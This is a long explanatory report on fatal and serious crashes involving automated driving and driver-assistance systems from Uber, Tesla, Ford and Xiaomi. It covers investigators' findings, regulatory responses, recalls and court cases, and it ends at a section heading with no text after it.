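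The driver-facing camera could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber couldn't document how often they did so because it recorded only the checks that found a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Its disciplinary rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine.

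Finding 18 cases in so few checks suggests that there were others. Uber knew before the crash that some operators used their phones, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but this must have worked less well once each operator was alone in the car. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

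Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the self-driving tests, employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations acted as safety manager without safety experience. Managers applied policies unevenly. For example, Uber required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez took neither. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but cited the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not apply its own rules consistently.

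The fleet's earlier crashes may have given the company false comfort. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents before Tempe, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. Uber cars hit something in only two cases. In one, the car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

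Streetsblog USA's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* mentions two earlier crashes in which the cars may not have identified objects in the road. In the NTSB's final account, only the collision with the bollard clearly fits that description. In the parked-car crash, an alert operator prevented something worse. The NTSB did not publish the fleet's mileage alongside its list of crashes, so readers can't use the list to calculate how often Uber's cars crashed per mile.

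### What Arizona and the federal government required

Arizona's rules also relied on the operator. A 2015 executive order allowed automated cars on the state's roads, with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car's movement if necessary. The governor signed another order 17 days before the crash, but its new safety requirements covered only cars with nobody inside. Developers of those cars had to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could stop safely on their own and complied with registration and insurance rules. The state had no process for checking these statements. Developers that kept an operator in the car only had to follow the rules that already applied to ordinary cars, so Uber never submitted an application or a statement.

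The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but left the rules unchanged. When the NTSB published its findings in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

The board contrasted Arizona with two states that reviewed developers' plans. California required a permit for testing. Pennsylvania's system was voluntary, but all six developers testing there had applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving its permit. Pennsylvania published its guidance four months after the Tempe crash, partly in response to it. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked developers to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training.

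The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether such state rules improved safety. Uber had a phone ban, cameras and a training course, so an application might not have exposed its weaknesses. Reviewers would have had to ask how often anyone watched the camera footage, though they would have noticed more easily that Uber had no safety plan.

At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit a "safety self-assessment" describing their approach in 12 areas, but did not require or evaluate these documents. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Uber submitted its assessment more than seven months after the crash. NHTSA's guidance merely encouraged developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was "reasonable and appropriate".

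NHTSA presented the self-assessments as a way to build public trust through openness. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that NHTSA wanted to advance the technology without stifling innovation, and that it should put safety first. The NTSB recognised that a standard test for perception software would be hard to write, so it asked NHTSA to review how developers ran their own tests. NHTSA could do that without first deciding how well the software had to drive.

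Neither NHTSA nor the states were clearly responsible for a car like Uber's, in which the software drives while a person supervises it.

### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations in December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers that test on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment |
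| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments on a continuing basis, including how developers monitor operators' attention |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the measures recommended to Arizona |
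| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system |

NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, but a year later the NTSB asked again, in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), for a requirement that developers make safety-critical information about test systems available for evaluation. NHTSA also lists as open a related 2020 recommendation that it consider school buses when it examines self-assessments of automated test vehicles.

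The NTSB later commented on a proposed rule for automated trucks, calling a countermeasure to automation complacency an absolute necessity. It attached a list of recommendations on automated vehicles that still needed action from the Department of Transportation and others. It is less clear how Arizona and the motor vehicle administrators' association responded to the recommendations they received.

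Uber had started work on a safety management system before the NTSB recommended that it adopt one. Such a system is an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work, an approach best known from aviation. Uber created a separate safety department, hired people with long experience in the field to lead it and expected to complete the system by 2024.

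When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber again put two people in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB praised the company for its transparency and added safety checks, according to The Nation Thailand.

### The criminal cases

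Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, Streetsblog USA reported. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, withdrew from the criminal investigation because their office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Prosecutors in Yavapai County took over and announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They sent the question of charges against Vasquez back to Maricopa County.

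Prosecutors charged the safety operator with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). A judge accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (law journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

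The Yavapai prosecutors cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions about the company's safety culture. Those conclusions would not have settled whether Uber was criminally liable, but they describe failures by management as well as by Vasquez.

### Whether Vasquez took blame that belonged to Uber

The case for holding Vasquez responsible rests on her own choices. She knew that Uber banned phones, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Her main task was to watch the road, and she neglected it for a third of the trip. The Tempe police faulted her for disregarding her assigned job. If she had been driving an ordinary car, few people would have excused her for streaming a television show because her employer supervised her poorly.

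By contrast, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated car fails. It classifies Uber's car as Level 3, which would have allowed the operator to look away. But the NTSB judged that Uber intended its system to be Level 4, and Uber required her to watch the road throughout because the system was still under development. She also had more than an instant to respond, as the calculation from the end of the curve shows.

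The argument about Uber's earlier decisions is more persuasive. The company had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, then relied on lone operators and seldom checked the footage. It also designed software that gave no warning when it first detected an emergency. The camera system Uber installed after the crash would very probably have flagged Vasquez's 26.5-second look, which came 23.5 minutes before she reached Herzberg. A supervisor who saw that report could have called her back.

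In his statement, Landsberg condemned Vasquez's phone use. He also called Uber's removal of the second person an example of automation complacency, because the company had relaxed its oversight when testing seemed to be going well.

The evidence supports holding both Vasquez and Uber responsible. Her distraction was serious and avoidable, and Uber had left in place the conditions that made it likely and let it go unnoticed. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. They may find it easier to prove one person's negligence than a company's negligence across several management decisions, but that does not reduce Uber's responsibility.

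### The end of Uber's programme

Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off Vasquez, whom it had suspended after the crash. In December 2020, two years after it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, Uber agreed to sell the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The date by which Uber had expected to complete the safety management system was still more than three years away.

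## Tesla: highway assistance used on roads with crossings, then extended to city streets

Tesla designed Autopilot, its driver-assistance package, for roads without cross traffic, whereas Uber had developed its Tempe software for city streets. But Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on almost anywhere with painted lanes. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time it is on. Its cruise control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

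Two drivers using Autopilot died in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, when their cars drove under trucks that were crossing divided highways. Both roads had fast traffic and a median but, unlike freeways, also had junctions and driveways. The deaths are good evidence that highway systems fail on roads other than freeways, though neither happened in a city centre.

### The Williston and Delray Beach crashes

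On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck near Williston turned left across the path of an oncoming Tesla Model S on US Highway 27A. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its 40-year-old driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

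Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a truck left a farm driveway in Delray Beach to cross the southbound lanes of US 441. It slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. A Tesla Model 3 drove under its trailer at 69 mph without braking or swerving, killing the car's 50-year-old driver, who took that route to work every day. The figures come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

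| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Four lanes, earth median | Four lanes, earth median |
| Speed and limit | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Time since the driver last switched on Autosteer | About 6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use | None detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Wait before the first hands-off warning | 1 to 5 minutes | About 25 seconds |

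In both probable causes, the NTSB first named the truck drivers' failure to give way, then the car drivers' inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation.

There is strong evidence that the driver in the Williston crash was inattentive. Autopilot judged the driver's engagement by the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel. During the trip, the car displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which went on to a chime, and detected his hands seven times, which suggests that he took the wheel mainly when prompted. He last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. The road was straight, with a sight line of 1,132 feet (345 metres), so he had up to 10 seconds to see the truck, although it began its turn only partway through that time.

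The evidence is weaker for Delray Beach. The driver let go of the wheel for 7.7 seconds, but he could still have been watching the road, and he had less time to react. Another car passed in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only after that. A car at 69 mph travels 123 metres in four seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed 114 metres to stop from that speed, or about 80 metres from the speed limit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, which is plausible because he did not need to stop completely. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, and at the truck's 11 mph the rest of the trailer would have cleared the lane in about two more seconds.

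### What Tesla built the sensors to detect

Neither car recorded a collision warning or any automatic braking. Tesla had designed both functions to prevent rear-end collisions with a stopped or slower vehicle ahead in the same lane. The Williston car had a forward-facing camera and radar. If its software could not classify an object as a vehicle, the car braked for it only if both sensors detected it. Tesla told the NTSB that in the Delray Beach crash, the camera software did not track the truck consistently, and that its detections never matched the radar data.

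Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, which are especially dangerous at freeway speeds. Radar also has trouble with crossing traffic because it barely registers the speed of a truck driving straight across its beam. The truck's echo therefore resembles that of a sign or a bridge, which the software has to ignore to avoid braking for every overpass. The investigators did not attribute either missed detection to this effect. But a designer of freeway assistance could reasonably accept some weakness in detecting crossing traffic, because almost nothing crosses a freeway.

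After the Williston crash, NHTSA opened a defect investigation that covered 43,781 cars and ended in January 2017 (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). On a test track, the Model S avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing or turning across its path. None of the manufacturers that NHTSA contacted had designed their automatic braking for such crashes, and the agency concluded that Tesla's system had no design defect.

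That conclusion is sound if "defect" means that the brakes don't work as their maker intended. It doesn't settle whether Tesla should have let people use Autopilot where such crashes happen.

### Why drivers could use Autopilot on these roads

In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". A careful reader could have taken this to include US 27A, which is a highway in the ordinary sense. On the next page, Tesla narrowed this to roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla's listed conditions also excluded roads with cross traffic. The stretch of US 441 around the farm had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles.

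The cars did not enforce any of this. Once the cruise control was on, a driver could activate Autosteer wherever the camera detected lane markings.

Tesla's software used the type of road to limit speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should work at all. According to the NTSB, it treated the undivided state road where the Williston driver began his trip as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit there. It treated US 27A, which has a median, as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph.

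A median was also the wrong criterion for a system that could not detect crossing traffic. It separates a car from oncoming vehicles, but only ramps and bridges keep other traffic from crossing the car's path. Even if Tesla had restricted Autopilot to the roads it called "preferred", the driver could still have used it where he died.

### The demand for a lock and Tesla's reply

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. It argued that misuse would remain a risk as long as drivers could choose where to use the systems, and that cars could already identify the type of road they were on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had argued the same in 2016. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had installed such limits.

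The other five manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing, and it classified their responses as acceptable. Tesla sent no official response. NHTSA replied that it had no plans for such a check and would act if it found a pattern of defects. After the Delray Beach crash repeated the circumstances of the Williston crash, the NTSB listed both Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop the check as contributing causes.

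In a separate crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that absorbs impacts, and the driver died. During the investigation, Tesla argued that limits on the design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control. The NTSB nevertheless listed the assessment of design-domain risks among the safety issues in that crash.

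Tesla is right that SAE International's definitions leave this choice to the driver at Level 2, but a system can meet the definition of its level and still be dangerous on a particular road. Tesla's claim about attentive drivers is harder to accept, because it makes safety depend on people staying attentive to a machine that usually works, which they are bad at, and because it contradicts the limits in Tesla's own manual.

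Tesla tried to improve drivers' attention. A software update in September 2016 shortened the wait for the first warning and locked drivers out of Autosteer after three warnings. By 2019 the wait at 69 mph had fallen to about 25 seconds, long enough for a car to travel about 770 metres. In the Delray Beach crash, Autosteer had been on for less than 10 seconds, so no practical warning schedule would have reached the driver in time. A lock preventing the use of Autosteer on that road would have left the driver to steer, and people who are steering usually look where the car is going.

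Locking Autopilot out of highways with crossing traffic would take assistance away from attentive drivers, some of whom may be safer with it. Two deaths can't show whether Autopilot made these highways more dangerous overall. That would require crash rates for comparable driving with and without it, and the NTSB complained in 2017 that such exposure data were lacking. People who steer by hand also hit trucks that pull out in front of them, particularly when speeding. There is still a case for a lock even if Autopilot is no worse than an average driver, because Tesla knew that the system could not handle crossing traffic, advised against using it on these highways and had the map data to prevent it.

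### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

A jury considered who was responsible for a third Florida crash. On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Unlike the drivers in Williston and Delray Beach, the two victims had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

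Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe it was. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, but she upheld it in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supported" it.

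Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business and insurance groups supported the appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla, asking the court in July 2026 to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the figures above, that cut would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

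The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of both defects and misleading claims (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

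The jury attributed only a third of the responsibility to Tesla. It therefore rejected the strongest version of the company's position, that an inattentive driver bears all the responsibility, without endorsing the opposite view. A jury decides one case on the evidence in that case, and it cannot order Tesla to restrict Autopilot to freeways.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA could press for such a change through a recall. In 2021 it opened a new Autopilot investigation after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Unlike crossing traffic, stopped police cars and fire engines are also found in freeway lanes, where Autopilot is designed to be used. NHTSA later expanded the investigation to cover how Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

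In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from freeways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update still let drivers choose to use Autosteer on other roads.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ software under investigation for traffic safety violations*). It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and the agency's early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

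### Full Self-Driving on city streets

By then Tesla was also selling software for the streets where the Autopilot manual had warned against using Autopilot. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system like Autopilot. Subscribers in the United States pay $99 a month, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

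In the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, drivers were using highway software on roads with crossings. The city-street version removes that mismatch because it is supposed to handle junctions. But the driver now has to catch a wider range of errors, some of which develop quickly.

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using the software, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The incidents came from owners' complaints, the media and the reports that NHTSA requires manufacturers to file for certain crashes involving automation. The table divides the incidents by kind of error, and some complaints describe more than one kind.

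| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Media reports | Manufacturer crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, moved off during one or misread a signal | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

In all six red-light crashes, the Tesla entered the junction against the signal and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas had first come to a complete stop. Four of the crashes caused injuries. Freeway driving would not have tested how the software handles junctions with traffic lights.

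These numbers don't measure how often the software breaks the law, because complaints are allegations, drivers leave many errors unreported, and calculating a rate requires knowing how many junctions the cars crossed. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA concluded after working with state authorities that the problem might be repeatable. This suggests a specific error in how the software read that junction rather than chance. NHTSA says Tesla has since addressed the problem in Joppa, but a fix at one junction is little evidence that the software handles similar junctions correctly.

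NHTSA's main question is whether drivers have enough time to intervene when the software makes an unexpected manoeuvre. That time can be short even in a simple case. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 45 mph. It needs 67 metres to stop if it brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², and 29 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². A driver who expects comfortable braking has no reason to suspect a mistake until the car is 67 metres from the line. The driver then has 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing and to be braking hard. Intervening earlier would mean doing so at every red light, which would defeat the purpose of the system.

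A car that pulls away from a standstill during a red light is easier to stop in time, if the driver is still watching. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², it moves just over 2 metres in the first 1.5 seconds, and a driver who then brakes can usually stop it before it reaches the crossing traffic. But a driver whose car has already stopped correctly for a light has good reason to pay less attention.

In December 2025 the agency formally asked Tesla for information about how the software handles signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The review was still unresolved in October 2026, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

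The 58 incidents are not a complete record. CBS News mentions a 2024 crash near Seattle, involving Full Self-Driving, that killed a motorcyclist. The software is also not always the cause when a car equipped with it crashes. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

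### Glare, dust and a camera-only car

NHTSA's other inquiry into Full Self-Driving concerns poor visibility, which can affect a car on any kind of road. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar and relying on cameras alone. Glare or dust can obscure a camera's view, so Tesla added software to detect when the cameras were performing badly and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes and later identified nine, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

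A Level 2 system relies on the driver to step in when it fails, and a late warning undermines this. Drivers can compensate for a blinded camera only if they know about it. They may be able to see through glare that blinds the cameras, and the car may feel normal to them until it reaches the obstacle.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know when the company had deployed it or in which cars. The agency added that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to an undercount of the crashes.

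On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In the opening document, NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the software detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond, but it did not commit to asking whether Tesla should restore radar.

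Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators need the car's data to check his account. Digital Trends stresses that they had not confirmed that the software was active or that poor visibility played any part. If his account is right, the software failed on a freeway, in the kind of closure that had prompted NHTSA's investigation five years earlier, and the car's driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver.

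### Robotaxis in Austin

In June 2025 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with software meant to drive without a supervising driver. It began with about a dozen Model Ys, each carrying a human observer, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). The observers sat in the front passenger seat, where they could stop the car but not steer it, so they had less control than Vasquez had in Uber's test car.

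Within days, passengers' videos showed driving errors, including a car travelling in a lane for oncoming traffic, and NHTSA contacted Tesla about them. The wrong-lane error resembles those in the Full Self-Driving complaints. The videos are good evidence that mistakes happened, but they don't reliably show how common mistakes are, because people share the alarming trips rather than the uneventful ones.

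Tesla also reported to NHTSA several crashes from the service's first months. At the company's request, the agency withheld the crash descriptions from its public data. Outsiders could count the crashes but not tell whether a robotaxi had caused one or been hit by another car while standing still, a distinction that matters a great deal for so small a fleet.

The fleet had grown by the autumn of 2026, when NHTSA received a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceeded the lower speed limits in active school zones. The agency estimated that the petition covered about 1,000 vehicles, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The vehicles include 2026 Model Ys and the Cybercab, a two-seat car that Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had told the NTSB that the driver decides where Autopilot is safe to use, but it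 cannot give that answer for a car designed without driver controls.

The petition cites four incidents and links to three videos, but reports no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October. According to La Opinión, this is not a formal defect investigation, and NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to start one.

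## Ford and Xiaomi, 2024 and 2025: highway assistance and obstacles at speed

In three crashes in 2024 and 2025, cars were using driver assistance on the kind of road it was designed for. Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot almost anywhere, but Ford restricted the hands-free mode of its BlueCruise system to approved stretches of freeway. In just over a week in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles on freeways, and three people died. A year later, three students died in China when a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance hit a barrier at roadworks on an expressway, the equivalent of a freeway.

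BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so drivers must watch the road even in hands-free mode, which works at up to 80 mph. A camera on the steering column tracks their gaze, and the car warns them if they look away for five seconds. Drivers can use BlueCruise's hands-on mode on any type of road.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The speed limit was 70 mph. The Honda's driver died. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), his blood alcohol was probably almost four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

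The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds. The road was straight and lit, and some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver, who reached the Honda at least five seconds before the Ford did, avoided it with a quick lane change.

He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again at 8 seconds, when he still had about 270 metres to stop. But Ford's software reset its five-second timer whenever it detected a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. In the last five seconds he kept returning to the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and the software classified him as attentive throughout. The NTSB puts his total time looking ahead in those five seconds at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and at about one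 second in another.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March, a Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of his car.

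The NTSB estimated that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Two seconds before the impact, the car photographed her facing forward and holding what looked like a phone between the steering wheel and the windscreen. It was in line with the road, so the monitoring software recorded her as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when the NTSB announced its findings in March 2026, Newsday reported.

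She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit, which had been reduced from 55 mph to 45 for roadworks. Ford offered a cruise control that follows the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to run up to 20 mph over the limit. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so unless the camera read the temporary signs, even the speed-limiting version would have allowed 75 mph. The car did not record whether she had switched that version on.

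The car recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before the impact. At first they tracked a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. They then detected nothing until 0.4 seconds before the impact, when they picked up a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. The software gave this detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, below the 5 required for automatic emergency braking. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Even braking at 7 m/s² over those 15 metres would have slowed the car only from 72 mph to about 64.

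The equivalent module in the San Antonio car saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power, so it is unknown whether the car's sensors detected the Honda.

### Why a stopped car is hard to detect from a fast one

Ford had programmed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, or 62 mph according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). A vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never registered it moving, so the cruise control could still respond to a car that braked to a halt ahead, as in a traffic jam, but not to one that had stopped before coming into range. Both Fords were traveling above the threshold, so their cruise control would not have slowed them even if the sensors had detected the stopped cars.

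Ford made this choice to avoid false alarms. Radar is very good at separating objects by speed, but everything stationary, whether a stopped Honda, a road sign or a bridge, approaches a car travelling at 75 mph at about 75 mph. To tell these objects apart, the software needs to know exactly where each echo comes from. At 150 metres, a 12-foot lane spans only 1.4 degrees, and a bridge 5 metres above the road is less than 2 degrees above the radar's horizon. Many car radars cannot measure angles that finely, particularly vertical ones. At 15 metres, the lane spans about 14 degrees and the object is much easier to place, but the car has too little time to brake.

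Many systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects, or give them less weight, until a camera confirms that the object is a vehicle, because signs and bridges far outnumber stopped cars on a freeway.

At night that confirmation may come late. An image from the Philadelphia car's forward camera, taken 2 seconds before impact and about 64 metres away, shows only lights or reflectors. The Elantra is recognisable in the next image, at about 30 metres. The car saved these images at very low resolution, so the software may have had a better view, but the car's camera system never identified a threat.

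Automatic emergency braking is a separate function, and Ford's manual said that it worked for stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. But Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems that combine radar and cameras to identify a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it in conditions like these. When Ford built the cars, the main American tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went no higher than 25 mph, and the European test went no higher than 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests, but a system that did nothing at 70 mph could pass them all.

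Ignoring uncertain fixed objects is defensible in ordinary cruise control, where the driver is still steering and has a reason to look ahead, but much harder to defend in a system that invites drivers to take their hands off the wheel. Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, well above the speed at which the cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles, and the owner's manual didn't mention that cutoff. Capping hands-free mode at 65 mph would have closed the gap, although a car doing 65 on a 70 mph freeway would hold up other traffic.

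### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

The Xiaomi SU7 detected the obstacle in its lane. Caixin (2025) reported that the car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui province, at about 10:44 pm on 29 March 2025. Xiaomi's navigation-assisted mode, which manages speed, lane changes and ramps, had been on for less than 20 minutes, and the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel, according to Fortune (2025). Roadworks had closed the lane, and barriers diverted traffic to the opposite side of the road, according to Xiaomi's statement in CarNewsChina (2025).

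Carscoops gives the sequence from Xiaomi's log. At 10:44:24 the car warned of an obstacle and began to brake. One second later the driver took over, steered left by 22 degrees and applied 31 percent brake pressure. After another second the driver was steering very slightly right and braking at 38 percent. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph) and caught fire. All three people inside died.

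The warning came 2 to 4 seconds before the collision, according to Xiaomi's log as reported by Global Times. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports three seconds between the takeover and the impact, which fits the upper end of that range. If the car travelled at 116 km/h for the first second and then slowed steadily to 97, it covered about 62 metres in 2 seconds or about 121 metres in 4.

These figures come from Xiaomi, which has an interest in how the public divides the blame between its software and the driver. The company's timings also don't show why the software reacted so late to a lane closure. The authorities in Tongling set up a special investigation team, according to Shen, a reporter for the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

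### How much warning a driver needs

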